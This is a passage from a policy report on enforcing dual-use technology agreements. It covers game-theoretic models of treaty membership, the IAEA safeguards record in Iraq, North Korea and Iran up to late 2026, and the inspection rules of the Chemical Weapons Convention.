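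Suppose that, among the original ten states, each remaining member imposes a loss of 0.6 on any state that leaves, for instance by restricting trade. A state with *m* other members then gets *m* − 4 by staying and 0.4*m* by leaving.

| Other members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 |

A member is better off staying only if at least seven others are in, so the regime has a tipping point at eight members. Once it has eight, every member has its own reason to stay and any outsider has a reason to join. If membership is below eight, every member has a reason to leave, and each departure strengthens that reason for the rest. Barrett points out that penalties on outsiders make joining a treaty resemble a coordination problem, in which each state prefers to join if enough others do. The founders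 could avoid starting below the tipping point by agreeing that obligations take effect only once eight states have ratified.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the United States decides whether to join after the other rich countries have. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off if the tariff were 4 per cent.

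He then ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to secure all the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average world carbon price than a $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the penalty. A club can therefore demand more of its members than a treaty without penalties can, but members will leave if it demands too much.

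Nordhaus makes his club easier to sustain by assuming that outsiders never retaliate and that a small tariff makes the country imposing it better off, so members have no reason to hold back from punishing outsiders. A regime that punishes by refusing to sell reactor fuel or computer chips is in a weaker position, because its members lose the sales.

### Members that would be better off without the regime

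Real states differ in how much exclusion would hurt them. Suppose one of the ten trades little and would lose only 0.3 for each member that remains if it left. With nine others in, it would save 4 by leaving and lose 2.7, so it will leave unless somebody pays it at least 1.3. The other nine would gain by paying, since they would lose 1 each if it left, but each would rather the other eight paid. Barrett sees the same problem in the ozone treaty, where the difficulty became getting rich countries to pay poor ones for their cuts.

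Payments also invite haggling. Nordhaus imagines three regions that divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote. An equal split gives each 100, but two regions can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. A different pair can then overturn that deal, and the same is true of any other split. He therefore leaves payments out of his club, though he would excuse the poorest countries from its obligations.

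Suppose instead that one of the ten depends heavily on trade, so that it would lose 1.2 for each remaining member by leaving, and that it loses 11 through restraint. With nine others in, it gets −1 by staying and −1.8 by leaving. It stays, although it would have had 0 if the regime had never existed. Membership therefore does not prove that a state benefits, even if the state complies and never threatens to withdraw.

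If both of these unusual states belong to the same group of ten, the one that trades little leaves first. That leaves the dependent state with only eight fellow members. It would get −2 by staying and −1.6 by leaving, so it leaves too, though it is still worse off than with no regime. The failure to pay one member 1.3 has then left the eight ordinary states exactly at the tipping point, where one more departure would make the regime collapse.

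In 12 per cent of cases in Nordhaus's simulations, a region was similarly left worse off than it would have been with no club. South Africa and Eurasia lost most often, because their economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce and they had to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs. Barrett argues that penalising a country with no interest in a treaty's aim would not necessarily be fair, and that compensating it for the cost of complying helps to make the penalty fair. In the ten-state example, a payment of 1 would leave the dependent state as well off as it would have been without the regime.

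### Managing or enforcing compliance

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, blame most breaches on ambiguous treaties, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. A ministry with two trained officials may file its declaration late, for example, or a government may honestly read "for farming" more loosely than the inspectors do. Chayes and Chayes therefore think that self-interest, the reason this report has given so far for states breaking or leaving agreements, doesn't explain most breaches.

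If Chayes and Chayes are right, a regime mostly needs clear rules, ways of settling disputes, and technical and financial help. They also distrust sanctions, which only major powers can impose alone and which work best against weak states. They think transparency helps even without punishment, because a government that expects to be found out expects to gain less from cheating.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply but doubt that we can learn much about enforcement from this. They compare the record to that of a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite rehearsing less, because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If restraint required each of the ten states to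 give up 0.9 instead of 5, all of them would comply without any penalty, and the treaty would have a perfect record without having changed their behavior.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between a treaty's depth and the punishment needed to enforce it with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A country that cheats gains until the other notices and raises its own tariffs. To support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the other country must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the chosen payoffs, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the treaty gets deeper.

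Their historical evidence includes the American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. A treaty that demanded more, such as the Washington naval treaty, is a better test. Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. One of its cruisers was 20 per cent over the announced size, which is hard to blame on vague drafting or a lack of skilled officials.

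The best evidence against the theory of Downs and colleagues is the treaties of 1987 and after, which made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for punishment. They reply that the Soviet system was changing so fast that nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it lets them set that evidence aside. They also concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure how well states comply overall, and that a general tendency to comply is a working assumption.

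The two approaches can support each other, as the rules against oil pollution by tankers show. When the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. From 1978, the rules instead required equipment that inspectors could easily check, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate. Because breaches were now obvious and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, compliance became almost perfect. This suggests that a dual-use regime should help a government that files a poor declaration and reserve penalties for one that hides a plant.

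### Collusion among the major powers

Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each member would prefer that another did it. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in the nuclear case by colluding. The early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both countries' alliances, through French policy in NATO and the Soviet split with China. By working together they shared the burden of enforcement, and neither had to worry that the other would exploit its restraint.

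Even superpowers could coerce only a few countries, so the treaty relied on most of the others to comply willingly in return for what it gave them. But their willingness depended partly on the coercion, because a government gives up a weapon more readily if it expects its rivals to go without it too. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and did not want to, but might change its mind if West Germany acquired them.

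In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) models how the superpowers treated different states. A state gains *z* from having nuclear weapons when its rival has none, and building them costs *c*. It joins the regime if the reward for joining plus the penalty for staying out is at least *z* − *c*. Offering every state the reward that the most reluctant one requires would be very expensive. It is cheaper to write one treaty for states that need little persuading, make separate deals with those that need more, and exclude and punish the rest.

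Mexico, Peru and Morocco ratified the treaty quickly to gain access to nuclear fuel and technology. South Korea needed more persuading. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its forces in South Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In Verdier's model, these separate deals avoid the haggling that worried Nordhaus because the nuclear powers are treated as a single player that sets the terms. Collusion among those powers would make this possible.

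Historians and political scientists debated the theory in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Leopoldo Nuti thought it underrated Soviet fears about West Germany and the effect of nuclear parity, which pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. He added that broader strategy took priority whenever it conflicted with non-proliferation. Hal Brands gave the example of Pakistan. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary said of American objections to its nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". These points are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's claim that the regime greatly reduced proliferation, but collusion between the superpowers was evidently less reliable than the word suggests.

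Superpower collusion may also have depended on the Cold War. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American policy against proliferation is becoming less effective, and *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) considers how the major powers might revive their cooperation. Collusion has a further limit for technologies such as advanced AI. The superpowers agreed to stop others from getting what they already had, but they would find it harder to enforce a limit that applied mainly to themselves.

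### What holds members, and when it fails

The simplest incentive is reciprocity, in which each side complies because the other does. It works best between two rivals. In a treaty with many members, a state that responds to a breach by withdrawing also ends its cooperation with everyone who kept the rules. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) therefore favour responses within the agreement, such as commissions that settle irregularities, or the "snapback" of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. They also point out that North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prompt a rush of other withdrawals.

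Reciprocity fails when one side expects a lasting lead. Suppose that one of the ten states loses 12 from restraint instead of 5, because it would give up a large advantage. With the ordinary exclusion penalty, it gets −2 by staying and 3.6 by leaving. To keep it in, the others would have to raise the total penalty from 5.4 to at least 11, and they may have little to withhold from a state that itself makes the best version of the technology. Weisiger (2024) adds in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that leaders of the great powers don't see failure to agree as very harmful, and that each fears looking too eager and having to make political concessions. Cold War leaders held similar views until the Cuban Missile Crisis changed their minds.

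Vaynman, who counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, gives some reason for hope. She argues that rivals become more likely to sign one when domestic upheaval makes them less sure of each other's intentions. A government that had been certain its rival would cheat may then think a deal with strict enough monitoring is worth the risk. This would help explain the 1987 missile treaty, but it also suggests that such chances may be brief.

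The threat of losing market access can keep a state in the regime even when it has nothing to fear from its rivals, but only if enough members would carry out the threat. In the ten-state example, nine members impose a total loss of 5.4 on a state that saves 4 by leaving. If two of them quietly keep trading with it, the loss is still 4.2, but if a third does so, the loss falls to 3.6 and the state gains by leaving. Each member can assume that its own trade makes no difference, and the threat fails if three members act on that assumption. Barrett notes that harsher penalties usually cost more to impose, so the threats that would deter the largest breaches are the least credible.

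Like a supplier group, an offer of access to technology works only while members control the supply. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, and could refuse it to any state that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. If a regime teaches its members to make the technology themselves, as a programme of technical aid might, it gradually loses this leverage.

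A security guarantee addresses the fear that makes a state want nuclear weapons. Norway, a NATO member, ruled them out, while Sweden, which stayed outside the alliance, kept a nuclear programme until 1972. But a guarantee works only as long as the ally believes that the protector would fight. Verdier attributes faster nuclear work in North Korea, Iraq and Iran partly to the loss of Soviet protection around 1990. Brands wonders how much of the effect in places such as West Germany came from the guarantee rather than from the American troops stationed there.

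Members also get early warning of what others are doing. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, the United States got information that helped it respond to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, even though it already doubted that Russia was complying. Egel and Vaynman say that governments can share such information more easily than secret intelligence, because sharing it doesn't expose their sources. Early warning gives a state little reason to stay, however, if it can learn as much from its own satellites, or if the warning comes too late to act on.

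Money can compensate a state that would otherwise lose by complying, but it may also reward states for becoming dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how Japan and North Korea both used their ability to produce plutonium to pressure the United States. It argues that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it can first make material for a bomb. As the state progresses further, its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. A regime that pays only states near that point gives others a reason to approach it, so payments should depend on the cost of complying, not on how threatening a programme looks.

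A state that breaks an agreement may damage its reputation and find it harder to get others to sign future ones. This matters less to a government that expects to need few agreements, or that can plausibly deny the breach. But Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a government caught developing weapons is more likely to return to compliance if it can claim that its work was always peaceful, because it avoids the embarrassment of backing down in public. Inspectors may therefore have a better chance of ending a programme if they do not insist on a confession.

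These incentives act on governments, which also answer to domestic interests. In the ten-state example, a country is 1.4 better off inside the full regime than outside it. But if one industry bears the whole cost of 5 while everyone shares the benefits, that industry has a strong reason to lobby for leaving, and few others have much reason to oppose it. Exclusion can create an opposing lobby, because exporters would lose their markets if the country left. Downs and colleagues suspect that leaders allow for such pressure when they negotiate trade agreements, setting penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when a powerful industry demands that they cheat.

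## The record of nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspection has a longer record than monitoring of any other dual-use technology, and it began as a second choice. In March 1946 a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson published a plan for controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group of consultants who wrote it, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that inspectors could not make national atomic programmes safe. The same plants can produce material for power stations and bombs, so inspectors would always have to guess what a government intended. Each government would also want its own plants in case its rivals cheated.

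The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. States would keep only safer activities, such as running small research reactors. This would simplify detection, since any enrichment plant in national hands would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a monopoly.

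The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first, and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto in a council where it expected to lose most votes, and the authority's surveys for uranium would have opened its territory to foreigners. A Soviet veto ended the plan in 1948.

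Nobody has tried international ownership on this scale, so its failure in 1946 is little evidence of whether it would have worked. The talks broke down over who would give up an advantage first. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of declared plants. Washington rejected the offer as too weak, but states later settled for something close to it. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957 under a statute that made it responsible for spreading atomic energy as well as guarding against its military use.

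### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The IAEA glossary sets out most of its main terms. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons under Article II.

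Article III requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids any member to supply them with nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, unless safeguards will cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later based its export controls on that rule.

Safeguards cover only peaceful uses, so a standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, mentions continuing talks with the agency on how to verify Australia's planned nuclear submarines. Weapon-grade fuel can stay for decades inside a submarine reactor, where inspectors can't easily measure it.

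In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The article does not exclude enrichment, so a member may legally build a plant that could make bomb material within weeks. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors. Critics call the treaty discriminatory because of this difference between the two classes of member.

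Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government can therefore acquire sensitive nuclear plants under Article IV, with foreign help, and then withdraw before using them for weapons. The treaty's defence against this is mostly political, since other governments have three months to persuade the state to stay.

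### Safeguards at a plant

A state begins by giving the agency the plant's design and a declaration of its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the material in much the same way as an auditor checks a warehouse. For any period, the basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a fuel factory starts the year with 20 tonnes of uranium, receives 100 and ships 95, it should have 25 tonnes left. If stocktaking finds 24.9 tonnes, 100 kilograms are missing, but a 0.3 per cent error in measuring the receipts could account for 300 kilograms. If the uranium is enriched to 4 per cent, the missing material contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 as significant for low-enriched uranium, which is the amount in 1,875 kilograms of this fuel.

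Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. The traditional seal is a copper cap on a loop of wire, with unique markings inside, which inspectors cut off and take back to Vienna to check. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes a newer kind that they can check on the spot by comparing photographs. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have kept recording, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of where the material has been. If that account breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again and work out what happened during the gap.

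A team of two to ten inspectors usually starts with the plant's records. They may then count spent fuel assemblies from a bridge over the cooling pond, using a camera that detects the fuel's faint blue glow. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust, which laboratories test for traces of nuclear material without knowing where it came from. Particles enriched to 60 per cent would cast doubt on a plant's claim that it enriches uranium only to 4 per cent.

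In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent a total of 14,600 days in the field, and the agency had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards. That averages about 11 inspector-days per location, although many need far fewer and large plants need many more.

Every year, staff in Vienna combine all this with satellite images and other information to draw a conclusion about each state. For most states, the IAEA concludes only that the material they declared stayed in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion", that all their nuclear material did, requires evidence that nothing is hidden. The agency learned from Iraq how much the narrower conclusion could leave out.

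### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited a few declared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. At Tarmiya it had been installing electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies had largely missed the separators too.

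After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make one bomb from declared material, using highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors were checking the fuel about every six months, too rarely to give warning. The Gulf War stopped the work before Iraq had extracted the uranium.

This was a failure of detection, caused partly by the rules. The agency had a legal right to request a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never used the right for that purpose and had little information about where to look. The episode is less informative about how to respond to violations, because Iraq's defeat in a war over Kuwait opened the country to inspectors, and few violators will face anything similar.

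Iraq still resisted the inspectors. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with separator parts. That September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents. Even so, by 1998 the agency had dismantled the nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapon material. The separate UN inspectors responsible for missiles and chemical and biological weapons had more unanswered questions, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and kept poor records.

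Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors who had little left to find, partly because he feared espionage. The fear had some basis. American intelligence had used the UN mission to eavesdrop on the services that protected him, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' sites. He also wanted Iran to think that he might still have dangerous weapons. American officials had suggested that sanctions would last as long as he held power, so he had little to gain from cooperating.

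Inspectors returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. By 2003 inspectors could detect violations well enough, at least in a country where they had such exceptional powers. But the governments that went to war trusted their own suspicions more than the inspectors' findings, so ending the programme did not protect Iraq from invasion.

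### The Additional Protocol

The agency's main reform after the Iraqi discoveries was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021), the protocol requires a state to provide information on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and to give inspectors access to all of it. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, which would have let them into the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. States must also report relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, even if no nuclear material is present.

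The protocol makes hiding a programme harder, but inspectors still need a satellite image, a defector or a trace of nuclear material to lead them to a small undeclared workshop. It is also voluntary. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, among others, declined it for decades, and a state that wants to keep a secret plant can do the same without breaking any rule.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

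Inspectors took samples at the plant and used the americium in them to work out when the plutonium had been separated. Separated plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After one year, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after three years about 14 per cent has. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

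Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months of gaining access. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that appeared to hold hidden nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

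The response was much weaker than the detection. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and China opposed sanctions. Washington considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of its past operation. It also left the IAEA, though the agency still considered the safeguards agreement binding.

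Later that year the United States offered fuel oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze at Yongbyon. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, during which the site produced no new plutonium. But the deal postponed the inspections that could have settled how much plutonium North Korea already had, and it did not stop a secret uranium enrichment programme, which American intelligence agencies, not inspectors, uncovered. After the United States confronted North Korea about the programme in 2002 and stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

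Thirteen years passed between the exposure of the false declaration and that test, so more warning would hardly have helped. North Korea had a protector on the Security Council and could retaliate against South Korea. The main remaining way to influence it was to provide aid under an arrangement that either side could end. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea among the agency's aims.

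### Iran's 2015 deal

An Iranian exile group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors had not found it, but the rules Iran then followed didn't require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA had already introduced a stricter rule, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build. Inspectors soon found years of undeclared work, and in 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council.

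The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) traded relief from sanctions for limits on Iran's nuclear programme and unusually close monitoring. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in the form of a gas compound. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. Inspectors also followed uranium from the mills onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a joint commission could settle the dispute, with the whole process taking at most 24 days.

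Inspectors monitored centrifuge workshops to address the problem of small secret plants. To equip one, Iran would have had to divert centrifuges from the supply that inspectors were counting or set up a second supply in secret. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the limits. In May 2018, the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions.

A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and inspectors reported each step. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60 per cent, and in 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras. The agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Detection had worked while the bargain lasted. The bargain failed because one party stopped keeping its side while Iran was complying, which gave Iran less reason to accept the inspectors.

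### Iran after the bombing

By spring 2025 the IAEA's board had asked for a full account of possible undeclared material in Iran, which the agency provided in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions, the agency could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States later joined the attack.

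In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, which the IAEA (2025) called a step in the right direction. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. The joint American, British, French and German statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Quad, 2025) records that the Security Council had by then brought back six earlier resolutions against Iran.

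A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran that month and had resumed only one, at the Bushehr power station, when Grossi reported to the board in June (IAEA, 2026). Later in June the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. Grossi said it gave inspectors access, but two days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026). Iran told the board in September that American attacks had resumed about three weeks after the accord (Najafi, 2026).

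In November 2026 IAEA inspectors were still shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that they had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

The most worrying gap concerns Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's significant quantities. Grossi has said that it could be enough for up to ten bombs, though this doesn't mean that Iran has built any. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. They had not done so for 17 months. Grossi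 said in June that their first task on returning would be to check whether their seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

Najafi argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them under attack, and that the agency was the first to leave. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. The four Western governments reply, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances and that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to stay away.

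Iran's argument is reasonable for weeks of active bombing but weaker for a year and a half. Iran did not tell the agency where the Isfahan plant was, although doing so would not have required anyone to go there. The point about diversion also proves less than Najafi suggests, because under a standard safeguards agreement the board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, even without proof that any took place. War does not always prevent verification either, at least when the state wants inspectors there, as Ukraine did. The EU (2026) notes that the agency reached its ordinary conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, despite material it could not check.

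Iran's fear of what inspectors might reveal is harder to dismiss. If the uranium survived, an attacker could use an accurate report of its location to target it, which is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model. In November, Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidentiality. Reuters and the Associated Press quoted the agency's confidential report on the day it went to member states. But a government secretly preparing a bomb would raise the same objections, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without the inspections that Iran refuses.

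The response has been forceful but disorganised. Israel and the United States bombed the plants over several days, starting the day after the board's finding, while the board put off for more than a year the formal report that its statute requires. Russia and China do not accept that the Security Council's old resolutions are back in force. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but it ended the monitoring of the material they had produced.

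### The regime in late 2026

These disputes have also affected the treaty's review conference, where members meet roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

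Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional issues also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, sees wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong. The treaty's obligations don't depend on a final document, members still expressed general support for the treaty, and neither earlier failure led any of them to leave. But members who can't agree on what to say about Iran are unlikely to agree on tougher inspections or a penalty for withdrawal.

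Inspectors have nevertheless continued to gain legal powers in more states. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Guinea and Somalia added the protocol in 2026, which would bring the total to 146 if no other state has joined or left. The agency reached its broader conclusion for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement. It could draw no conclusion for states that still have an outdated agreement designed for countries with very little nuclear material. These states probably pose little danger, but nobody can verify this.

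The International Atomic Energy Agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, or about €115,000 for each location under safeguards. Governments add money, equipment and expertise voluntarily, so the system depends partly on the goodwill of its richer members. A larger budget would pay for more frequent visits and better laboratories, which might have helped in Iraq in the 1980s. In Iran, however, the obstacle is permission to enter, as the agency says it could resume inspections at short notice.

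## The record of chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate, only a support office of about four people in Geneva. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapon for everyone, with no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, and governments have cheated on both. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of what difference inspectors make, because biological work is also easier to hide.

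### Three lists of chemicals

The chemical treaty defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is lawful if its owner holds it for farming, medicine, industry or another permitted use, in an amount that suits that use. This wording covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't identify which chemical plants inspectors should visit. The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, for that purpose.

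| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Plant must declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Small laboratory amounts | Any declared plant |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold a combined total of no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. The declaration thresholds for a few Schedule 2 chemicals are lower than for the rest. Countries must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, because owners could convert some of these plants to weapons work. Chlorine is on none of the lists because waterworks everywhere use it, but gassing people with it is plainly a violation.

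### Inspections by routine and on demand

Governments collect these figures from companies and declare them to the OPCW every year. Inspectors visit a selection of plants to check the declarations and confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. By mid-2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

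Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, so the average declared site could expect one roughly every 20 years. Even if every inspection exposed any violation, a 1 in 20 chance of inspection each year would deter an owner only if the loss from getting caught were at least 19 times the gain from cheating. The real odds of catching a violator are better than this, because inspectors visit riskier plants more often and an owner who cheats for several years faces the risk each year.

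Routine visits can't reach an undeclared plant, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can ask for one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Under the treaty's "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The treaty's verification annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the OPCW's head to send a team as soon as possible. The host may argue about the perimeter and cover sensitive equipment, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. In the meantime, inspectors can watch what leaves the site.

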